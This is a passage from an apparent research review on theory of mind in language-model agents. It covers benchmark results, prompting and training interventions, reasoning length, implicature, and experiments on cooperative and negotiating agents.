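| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models often answered as though the character knew what the story had told them, which is the mistake young children make about Sally's marble. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When asked to reason step by step, it gave the same wrong answer, writing that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, without considering whether the neighbour could know.

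The judgement question is more ambiguous than the other two, because "reasonable" could refer to the result as well as to what Mary knew. A model could also score 100% on recognition by always answering "No" to the first question, because the main character is unaware of the key fact in every story. Testing models on stories in which Mary opens the can first would show which ones track what she knows.

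### Reminders, worked examples and retraining

Gu and colleagues also tested a reminder: after the model answers the mental-state question, the next prompt repeats that question and answer before asking about behaviour. This raised accuracy on the behaviour question from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A general instruction to think step by step raised it only to 62.8% and 77.2%. The reminder adds no information about the story, so the models must have been capable of correct predictions that they did not make without it.

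*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on SimpleToM. Llama-3.1-8B recognized mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. On the same two measures, GPT-oss-20B scored 100% and 69.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.4% and 50.7%.

They compared the reminder with two other kinds of help. One added a worked example to the prompt, in the form of a behaviour question from a similar story with its answer. The other, test-time training, used the same question and answer to adjust a small set of added weights, then reset them before the next question.

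| Model and question | No help | Reminder | Worked example | Training | Reminder and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour | 28.9% | 63.2% | 66.0% | 37.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgement | 26.2% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 26.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, behaviour | 50.7% | 62.0% | 60.5% | 55.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judgement | 74.0% | 85.4% | 45.4% | 74.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B, behaviour | 69.6% | 74.8% | 73.4% | 71.4% | 77.3% |
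| GPT-oss-20B, judgement | 3.1% | 17.6% | 26.8% | 5.3% | 18.7% |

The reminder accounts for most of the improvement on behaviour, and training adds a few points. The worked example helps all three models with behaviour but makes Llama and Qwen much worse at judgement. If the example had taught them to reason from what the character knows, both scores should have risen, so they may instead have learned a pattern in the answers.

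A general preference for negative answers could also explain part of the original gap. GPT-oss-20B always said that the character was unaware, and nearly always said that the character's action was not reasonable. The scoring method matters too. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities a model assigned to each possible answer, while Gu and colleagues had models write their answers. In Gu and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.1% on mental states, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. Its gap between recognition and behaviour is large with either method, at about 70 points for Saxena and colleagues and 50 for Gu and colleagues.

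### Missing ability or unused knowledge?

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or they may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. The reminder worked on behaviour questions, which favours the second explanation, at least for stories as short as Mary's.

Results on three other benchmarks are more mixed. OpenToM has longer stories with several characters, and the gap between recognition and application was never more than 8.5 points. Hi-ToM nests beliefs up to the fourth order and has no separate recognition questions. DynToM includes questions about how two people's beliefs, feelings and intentions change over five scenes. Qwen did better on these than on questions about a single scene.

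| Benchmark and model | No help | Worked examples | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 60.3% | 54.4% |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 60.6% | 40.7% |
| Hi-ToM, GPT-oss-20B | 32.6% | 39.5% | 47.3% |
| OpenToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 56.4% | 43.1% |
| OpenToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5% | 60.4% | 40.5% |
| OpenToM, GPT-oss-20B | 35.6% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
| DynToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 32.6% | 20.7% |
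| DynToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| DynToM, GPT-oss-20B | 13.0% | 13.3% | 13.2% |

The worked examples on these benchmarks usually concern the same story as the test question, so they can reveal facts that help with the answer. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge.

The best evidence that models lack the ability, rather than fail to use it, comes from DynToM. Even when Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states for every scene, Qwen answered only 42.2% of all the questions correctly, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%. Because the table supplied these states, recognition can't have been the obstacle. But Llama did better with worked examples than with the table, so its score with the table was not the best it could do. Both explanations remain open, and they may apply to different tasks. The largest of these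 models has 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Choosing whom to help

*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested whether models could choose an action themselves, rather than predict what a character like Mary will do. It used about 500 stories like Sally and Anne's, each with an added sentence saying that both characters would soon need the object. In one, Owen leaves a suit in a cupboard, and Nathan moves it to a basket after Owen has gone. The model can tell one person where the suit is, and should choose Owen.

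GPT-4 answered 93% of the original belief questions correctly but chose the right person only 50% of the time. The larger version of PaLM 2 dropped from 87% on the first task to 30% on the second, barely above the 26% expected from guessing. People chose correctly about 90% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then gave the models hints. Telling them that Owen would look in the cupboard helped a great deal, and so did telling them only that the useful information was about an object's location. Because the second hint contains nothing about anyone's beliefs, its success suggests that the main difficulty was finding the relevant inference among the many they could draw from the story. The later success of the reminder fits this explanation.

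A prompt can help with that search without revealing the answer. "Foresee and Reflect" has the model list what each character will probably do next and what problems they may face, then consider which action would help. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 50% to 71%, while ordinary step-by-step prompting made little difference. But when Zhou and colleagues inserted irrelevant forecasts, accuracy fell to 42%, below the score with no special prompt. The advantage also depended on the story. In a version with two objects and two rooms, GPT-4 scored 56% with Foresee and Reflect and 71% with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

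These results are from 2023, before reasoning models, which might find the relevant inference unaided.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on Hi-ToM, ToMATO (which asks about the mental states of speakers in a conversation) and ToMBench (which covers a wide range of social situations). These benchmarks mainly test whether models recognize mental states, so they give only indirect evidence about whether models act on what they infer. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's score first. The Qwen rows compare one model with its reasoning mode off and on.

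| Models | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

The reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench, worse in every pair on ToMATO, and had mixed results on Hi-ToM. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. The setting made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks.

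Short chains of thought helped ordinary models on Hi-ToM. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. However, these starting scores are three and six points lower, respectively, than the same models' scores in the table. Measured against the table's scores, the gains are about half as large.

Gong and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models often started from the answer options and looked for reasons to pick one. Hi-ToM lists 15 possible locations for each object. When the researchers removed the list, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They conclude that the options drew the reasoning models away from following the story step by step. An agent in a real negotiation rarely has a list of options, so this weakness may matter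 less in practice than in tests.

The limit on output length could also explain much of this. Gong and colleagues capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster in that range. A model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was sound. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the limit would affect them most. On fourth-order questions, R1 scored 19.6% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8%. Removing the list of options probably also shortens the reasoning, which would leave more room for an answer.

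In another experiment, Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after at most 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. Its score on Hi-ToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. They interpret this as evidence that long reasoning does harm, but a rise would also be expected if many chains had been reaching the original token limit before giving an answer. If that limit covered o3's hidden reasoning, it could explain o3's decline as well. Rerunning the tests with a much higher limit would settle the question.

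The limit probably doesn't explain every failure. Gong and colleagues read the failed chains and found real mistakes, such as assuming a character knew about something that happened after he had left the room.

Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave these models standard psychological tests and new stories based on the kinds of small changes that had made GPT-3 fail. The reasoning models coped better with changes in wording and story. The researchers attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, rather than to a new way of reasoning about minds.

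The two models with the best averages on SimpleToM were both reasoning models, but reasoning didn't guarantee a good result. Extra reasoning can't help much if none of it is about what the character knows. OpenAI's o1 scored 58.8% on behaviour prediction at its normal setting and 60.2% with high effort.

### What "some" comes to mean

Longer reasoning can also change how a model understands what people say. If the seller writes, "Some of the ports work," most buyers would conclude that at least one is broken, because otherwise she would have said "all". Linguists call this inference an implicature. It goes beyond the sentence's logical meaning, which is true even if all the ports work.

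Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, varied how long models thought and recorded which reading they chose. With full-length thinking, 30 of 40 open models moved towards the literal reading of "some", "or" or both, while four moved the other way. The share of answers taking "some" to mean "some but not all" fell by 51.3 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, and by 20.6 points in GPT-5 between the lowest and highest effort. The researchers allowed up to 8,192 tokens of thinking and did not count unfinished answers as literal, so a tight output limit is much less likely to explain the shift here.

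The effect depended on how long the model reasoned. Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" 37.2 points more often after 128 tokens of reasoning, but 21.8 points less often after 1,024. When Kou and colleagues cut its reasoning short at different stages, the model often gave the everyday reading at early cutoffs and rejected it at later ones.

Both readings are legitimate, so a literal one isn't necessarily a mistake, but a buyer's agent that took the seller literally might not ask which ports were broken. Thinking did help with meanings that depend on context. If the agent asks whether the battery lasts and the seller replies, "I usually keep it plugged in," the seller probably means no. On one set of indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points.

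Newer models don't all follow the pattern. Thinking made both versions of DeepSeek-V4 interpret "some" less literally, and whether it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more or less literal depended on the answer format. The shift therefore seems to come from how developers train particular models rather than from long reasoning itself.

### Newer models

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on real conversations in which people offered counselling or emotional support, or asked for donations. In the recognition task, the model reads part of a conversation and identifies what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, and how much they trust the other person. In the application task, it sees only a description of those mental states and picks the real continuation from four options.

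Most models scored at least 80% on recognition but around 25% or lower on application, no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83% on application, but it could reason before answering, while ordinary models had to answer at once. Its higher score could therefore reflect a better model, more time to think, or both. When Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini's reasoning to weaker models, some improved by up to 76 points, although good reasoning can come close to stating the answer.

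The application task is also harder than any a real agent would face, because a real agent can reread the conversation. Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation so that models couldn't choose a continuation just because it stayed on the same topic. Accuracy rose steadily as they restored more of the conversation.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing real action by placing teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information, and can send few messages. For example, one agent might know where a bowl belongs while only another can reach it. The agents have to complete the task and then answer questions about what their partners know. Every task had to be solvable by agents with access to all the private information, which rules out tasks that agents would fail only because they can't handle objects or find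 their way.

The researchers compared seven models on a standard set and a hard set. The figures for four of the models are averages over three attempts per task.

| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: beliefs correct | Hard: task done | Hard: beliefs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
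| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

No model completed any hard task on all three attempts. A manual review traced 93% of sampled failures to poor coordination, such as withholding information a partner needed or ignoring what a partner could not do.

The hard set exaggerates the gap, however. Juneja and colleagues generated its tasks mostly from examples that models had already failed, so the low completion rates are partly a result of how the set was made. Completing a task also takes many correct decisions, so a team that got each of six decisions right 63.3% of the time would finish only about 6% of its tasks, even if it used everything it knew. On the standard set, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly.

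A model can therefore be better at acting on beliefs about others than at inferring those beliefs. *Position* reports a trained reasoning model that played well against its partners but was worse at saying what they would do. In Xie and colleagues' games of hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 was also better at acting on a belief than at estimating it. Reminding that model to use its estimate would have helped little, because the estimate was wrong. A reminder is more likely to help an agent like the laptop buyer, which can say that the seller hasn't heard about the price cut but may not consider this when it makes an offer. The harness could have the agent state what the seller knows about current prices, then put the answer into the prompt just before the agent writes to her.

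## Does explicit theory of mind help agents that cooperate?

Agents that share a goal have no reason to mislead each other, but they can still fail because one doesn't know what another has seen, or because two start the same job at once. An explicit theory-of-mind step might solve either problem, but so might a shared record or an agreed rule. A fair experiment has to compare the step with these alternatives.

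### A written record of the search

Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*. Three agents built on GPT-4 had 30 rounds to find and defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Defusing a bomb required up to three wire cutters of different colours, used in the right order, and each agent carried only two of the three colours. Each agent could see the contents of the room it was in and send its teammates one message per round.

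The agents kept losing track of the game, trying to walk between unconnected rooms or searching for bombs that the team had already defused. Their prompts contained the rules but only the previous two rounds. Li and colleagues then had each agent keep a belief state, a short text recording facts such as each room's contents and each bomb's colour sequence, and update it after every observation. The researchers also asked the agents questions during play, such as whether a teammate in another room knew what Room 5 contained.

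| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to defuse all bombs | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Valid actions | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Questions about the agent's own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order questions about teammates | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order questions about teammates | 64.3% | 69.4% |

For comparison, a team trained by reinforcement learning on this game took 11 rounds, and a central planner with complete information took 6. The GPT-4 figures come from only three trials per condition, and current models can keep far more than two rounds in the prompt.

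The belief state also described the world rather than the teammates' minds. Li and colleagues suggest adding teammates' knowledge as an extension. Their agents therefore became better at inferring what others knew without any step devoted to doing so. This makes sense because whether a teammate knows the contents of Room 5 depends on where he has been and what others have told him, and an agent that has forgotten those facts can't work out the answer. The experiment supports the "belief" in belief-desire-intention more than it supports theory of mind.

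In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), agents working together in a simulated physical space coordinated better mainly when they had structured information about their partner's state. Having them explicitly anticipate the partner did not reliably improve coordination further.

### Two agents and two options

Agents that know the same facts still have to settle who should do what. Suppose the user has two agents looking for a laptop, and there are two promising sellers, A and B. The agents can't contact each other, and the second is useful only if it writes to a different seller from the first.

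Mu, Zeng and colleagues study this problem as a repeated game in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. In each of 15 rounds, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each receives 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match, so each can score at most 75. The agents start from a round in which they made the same choice, because otherwise about half of the pairs would coordinate by luck.

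For agent i with partner j, the paper's recursive definition of orders is

order 0: a_i = argmax_a Q(s, a)

order k: a_i = argmax_a Q(s, â_j, a), where â_j = π_j^(k−1)(s)

Here s is what the agent has observed, Q is the total reward it expects, π_j^(k−1) is the policy of a partner whose theory of mind is one order lower, and â_j is the action this policy predicts. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward, given that prediction.

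In the simplest version of the game, an agent sees only its partner's previous choice. If both have just chosen A, an order-0 agent assumes its partner will choose A again, so it switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to be order-1 and stay with A, so it switches to B.

When an order-0 agent plays with an order-1 agent, the order-0 agent switches to B, the order-1 agent stays with A, and they score. In the next round, the order-0 agent sees A again and chooses B again, so they keep scoring. Two order-1 agents both stay with A, each waiting for the other to switch. Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back. An order-0 agent and an order-2 agent also both switch, but for different reasons.

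Agents built on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, played as this reasoning predicts. Pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one scored 75 in all 30 repetitions, and all other pairs scored 0.

Mu and colleagues then tried four harder tasks. The first is the same game with a longer memory, in which each agent sees how often its partner has chosen each option. The next two are grid games in which the agents must reach their own targets without blocking each other. In the second grid, one agent has to step away from its target to let the other pass. The last task is a version of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen. The first two columns of the table show points. The others show steps, where fewer is better and a failure counts as the maximum (30 steps in the grids and 100 in the kitchen). Where the two players' orders differ, the figures average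 both ways of assigning them.

| Orders of the two agents | One-round memory | Longer memory | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |

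An agent that models its partner can do as badly as one that doesn't, and adding another order of theory of mind can make a successful pair fail.

Mu and colleagues explain this by depth of reasoning. In their account, an agent of order k coordinates best with a partner of order k − 1 or k + 1, because any other gap means too much or too little reasoning about the partner. But the two-option game supports a narrower conclusion, that the pair succeeds when one agent switches and the other stays, which happens whenever their orders differ by an odd number. By the same recursion, an agent of order 3 would expect its partner to switch and would stay with A, so it would succeed with a partner of order 0.

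### Estimating a partner's order

An agent doesn't know a new partner's theory-of-mind order. The adaptive agent in the paper simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and compares their predicted actions with the real partner's. One version, Follow-the-Leader, relies on the simulated partner with the fewest wrong predictions so far. The other, Hedge, gives each simulated partner a weight and multiplies it by e^−1 (about 0.37) after each wrong prediction. It then picks a simulated partner at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

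In the game with one-round memory, Follow-the-Leader and Hedge agents both scored between 70 and 75 with partners whose theory-of-mind order was fixed. When two adaptive agents of the same kind played each other, Hedge pairs scored 68.2 and Follow-the-Leader pairs scored 0. Two Follow-the-Leader agents start with the same assumption, make the same choice, see the same error and correct it in the same way, so their choices never differ. Two Hedge agents choose at random, so their choices can differ. The grid games gave a similar result: Follow-the-Leader pairs needed 20.9 and 27.2 steps, while Hedge pairs needed 7.6 and 8.6. In the kitchen, both kinds of pair needed about 51 steps.

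### What a coin toss can do

If randomness is what separates two adaptive agents, they might do as well with a much simpler rule, which is to repeat the last choice after a success and toss a coin after a failure. Two agents that follow this rule have an even chance of separating in each round until they succeed, so on average they lose one round and never fail again. Their expected score is 14 × 5 = 70, slightly above the 68.2 of two Hedge agents. The rule also averages 70 with partners of order 0, 1 or 2, because each of these either reliably stays or reliably switches after a failure. In this game, working out a partner's order gains at most one more round on average than tossing a coin.

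A convention would do better still. If the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet always takes A, the pair scores 75 without any modelling, and a single message could achieve the same. Mu and colleagues rule out both by design because they are studying how agents coordinate with strangers. Their example is two drivers who meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side. Countries deal with this danger by setting a rule about which side to drive on, and designers of agents can often set such rules too.

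The tasks are also unusually symmetric. Mu and colleagues rearranged the kitchen so that neither player had a natural role, which makes coordination harder. In most real teams, one agent is nearer to the job, has the right tool or has already started, and any of these differences can determine who should act.

To test when the effect weakens, Mu and colleagues added a third option to the game, still awarding points only for different choices, and raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0.1 to 0.9. With one-round memory, mismatched pairs now scored between 40.5 and 66.0, and matched pairs between 46.5 and 74.0. Agents choosing at random would average 50. The mismatched pair of orders 0 and 2 scored higher than the matched pair of orders 1 and 2. Mu and colleagues conclude that matching matters most when few actions are optimal and the agents choose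 rationally. Because they changed the number of options and the temperature together, the test can't show how much each contributed.

They also paired different kinds of agent in the kitchen. The adaptive agents averaged 48 to 49 steps, compared with 56 for agents fixed at first-order theory of mind and 65 for those fixed at order zero. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit model of its partner, also averaged 49.

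*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a related failure, which it calls the symmetry trap. When agents with a theory-of-mind step had to choose different targets, their predictions of each other's choices were wrong. They predicted correctly more than 70% of the time when they had to choose the same target, but plain ReAct agents already succeeded at those tasks.

Predicting teammates also takes more reasoning as teams grow. In a group of 100, an agent based on Hypothetical Minds named 92 of the other 99 in a single prediction step. Two other theory-of-mind agents named 26 and 6, and were largely guessing about the rest. *Theory of Scene* proposes that agents instead reason from a shared description of the whole situation, so the reasoning doesn't get longer as the team grows.

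### Ten guesses that must add up

The need to differ from teammates is even clearer in a game from *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025). Each agent in a group of ten names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses or exchange messages. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

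The natural method is to halve the remaining range each time, but it fails when every agent uses it. If the target is 204 and all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200. If they all guess 21, it is 210. To reach 204, they have to guess different numbers, such as six guessing 20 and four guessing 21.

Riedl compared three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second gave each agent a persona with a name, job and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly with GPT-4.1, which was tested on 200 groups per prompt. Riedl also ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models.

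| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The third prompt also includes the personas, so the effect of thinking about others is the difference between the last two columns. That difference is positive for one model and negative for three. Adding personas raised the success rate of all four. It didn't matter which personas a group had, so they may have helped mainly by making the agents different from one another.

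The third prompt made the GPT-4.1 groups better organized by some measures, but they did not solve the task more often. More groups developed stable differences between agents, and the current guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error better. Riedl interprets this as a shift from a collection of individuals to an integrated group. A further analysis suggests that the prompt improved performance indirectly through these changes, but the estimated effect was small and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

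The instruction was also weak, because it told agents to halve the range first and consider the others only as a secondary approach. Qwen3, which Riedl treats as a reasoning model, had particular trouble combining the two approaches. Its agents reasoned that 8 was too low and 9 too high, considered whether the others had changed their guesses, reread the instructions and began again, sometimes without ever giving an answer. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. BDI designers use similar commitment rules, and this one limited how long agents spent modelling each other.

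### Reading a partner's hint

The agents in these games had almost no way to communicate. Players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, can communicate slightly more. The team has to play cards of each colour in ascending order, but players see everyone's cards except their own. They can use a limited supply of hints to tell teammates the colour or number of some of their cards. A teammate who learns that a card is a 1 isn't told what to do with it, so they have to work out why the player gave that hint.

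*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models play Hanabi in groups of five. Whenever an agent gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the teammate to interpret the hint. The teammate wrote down its actual interpretation. Another model graded how well the actual interpretation matched the reason (first-order theory of mind) and how well the expected interpretation matched the actual one (second-order).

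Models with higher grades also tended to score more in the game. The correlation was 0.76 for first-order grades and 0.58 for second-order grades. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner accurately matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. That may be true, but 14 models are too few to establish it, because the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.58 runs from about 0.07 to 0.85, which includes 0.76.

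The correlation also doesn't show that good interpretation causes good play. A generally stronger model would probably be better at both. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B had almost the same first-order grade, 72.5 and 72.6 out of 100, but their game scores were 4.1 and 19.6 on a 100-point scale. Llama-3.3-70B had a higher first-order grade than either, 81.7, but a game score of only 7.2. Qwen3-30B is a reasoning model and the two Llama models are not, so the ability to track the cards and choose a sensible play may explain much of the difference. All the agents wrote these statements, so the experiment can't show whether writing them helped.

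### Human partners

People bring their own theory of mind to a team, and they can adapt to an agent that doesn't adapt to them. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired 68 people with agents built on GPT-4o mini in a real-time game of making burgers together. Each person played three games with an agent that had a module for inferring the person's intentions from their actions and messages, and three with an agent that lacked it, without being told which was which. The amount of communication allowed varied between groups. The figures are averages of each person's best score.

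| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to the team's score in any group. But after playing with the agent that had it, people agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me," by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect on "I understand the agent" was about half as large. In the groups where people could send messages, they also found the game easier with this agent.

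One possible reason for the unchanged scores is that people made up for whatever the simpler agent lacked. Many said they watched what the agent was doing and adjusted to it. A fixed, rule-based teammate can't do this, and with such a teammate the theory-of-mind agent averaged 136 points, while the simpler agent averaged 115.5. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but chance could well explain it, because each average comes from only ten games and the scores varied enough that the difference is about 1.6 standard errors.

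The experiment also shows a drawback of messaging. Groups in which nobody could send messages scored highest, and groups in which both sides could scored lowest. Most people who could write to the agent sent fewer than one message per game on average, and said that writing messages distracted them from the cooking. A message would solve the two-option game at once, but an agent working beside a busy person may do better to make its actions easy to understand.

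People often leave things out of their instructions. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tested whether agents could fill in the gaps. In a grid of locked doors, a simulated person walks up to a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" The gem the person seems to want is behind the red door and then a yellow one, so a helpful agent should bring both keys. An agent that follows the instruction literally brings only the red key, and the person gets stuck at the yellow door.

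Saad and colleagues wrote 20 such scenarios, some with clear instructions and some with incomplete or ambiguous ones. They compared two prompts for the agent. The basic prompt explained the rules and walked through two problems. The fuller prompt contained seven examples with step-by-step reasoning and extra rules, including an instruction to infer which gem the person wanted. Fifty-two students did the same task with roughly the information in the basic prompt.

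| | Goal inferred, basic prompt | Goal inferred, fuller prompt | Optimal actions, basic prompt | Optimal actions, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 55.0% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 30.4% | 51.3% |
| People | 80.4% | – | 86.2% | – |

With the fuller prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 inferred the person's goal about as often as the students did. Comparing the prompts doesn't isolate the effect of theory of mind, because the fuller prompt also contained more worked examples and more advice about the grid, such as how to keep the route short. A better test would give both agents the same examples and rules, and ask only one to state the person's goal before acting.

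DeepSeek-R1's results also show that recognizing a goal is different from acting on it. The fuller prompt helped it identify the goal in four more of the 20 scenarios, but the quality of its actions didn't change. In one scenario, the person asked for a red key when two red doors stood in the way. Under both prompts, DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearer key, then wrongly reported that walls blocked the way to the other key.

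## Does explicit theory of mind help agents that negotiate, persuade or compete?

A Hanabi player gives hints that she wants her teammate to understand. A laptop seller, however, has good reason to conceal the lowest price she would accept, and an opponent at cards may try to mislead. An agent that negotiates or competes has more to gain from working out what the other side is hiding than an agent that cooperates with a teammate, but it has worse evidence.

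When agents negotiate, persuade or compete, prompting them to write about the other party's mind has sometimes helped them, sometimes made little difference and sometimes helped the other party instead. Training agents to make useful inferences has worked better, although the experiments showing this used small models.

### Mental states between the turns of a conversation

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used Sotopia to test both prompting and training. Sotopia is a collection of role-played social situations in which each agent has a private goal. In one, two friends are camping on a cold night with a single blanket that one wants to share and the other wants to keep. A separate language model reads the finished conversation and scores how well each agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10.

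Before each message, the prompted agent writes down its own mental state and its partner's, and it can refer to both as it writes the message. One of the campers might write that his friend feels the cold more than he does and plans to keep the blanket.

The trained agent, ToMAgent, learns from simulated conversations. Given the first few turns of a dialogue, the model writes two hypotheses, each covering at least three of five kinds of mental state (beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge). It then writes two possible messages for each hypothesis, giving four candidates. A simulation continues the conversation from each candidate for up to four turns, with Qwen2.5-14B as the partner, and another model scores how far both sides achieved their goals. Hwang and colleagues keep every candidate with an average score of at least 9, or the best one if none scores that high. They then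 train the model to produce the selected mental states from the conversation, and the selected message from the conversation and the mental states.

This process selects hypotheses for their usefulness, not their accuracy, so it keeps a false belief about the partner if that belief leads to a message that works. The lookahead also happens only during training, so the finished agent doesn't simulate anything while it talks.

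The table gives goal scores on 14 scenarios that were hard for GPT-4, each played by five pairs of characters. Both agents in a conversation used the same model and method, and the scores are averages over the two.

| Model | Plain | Prompted mental states | Trained on messages only | Trained on mental states only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.23 | 5.42 | 5.88 |
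| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.26 | 5.86 | 5.70 | 6.30 | 6.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.22 | 4.80 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 5.68 |

Prompting alone also raised the score of GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, from 6.24 to 6.67. On the full set of 90 scenarios, it raised Qwen2.5-7B only from 7.26 to 7.30, while training on both brought it to 7.67. Many scenarios in the full set are cooperative, and both sides can get everything they want, so a model of the partner can add less. Even so, prompting still added about 0.6 points for each of the other two models on the full set.

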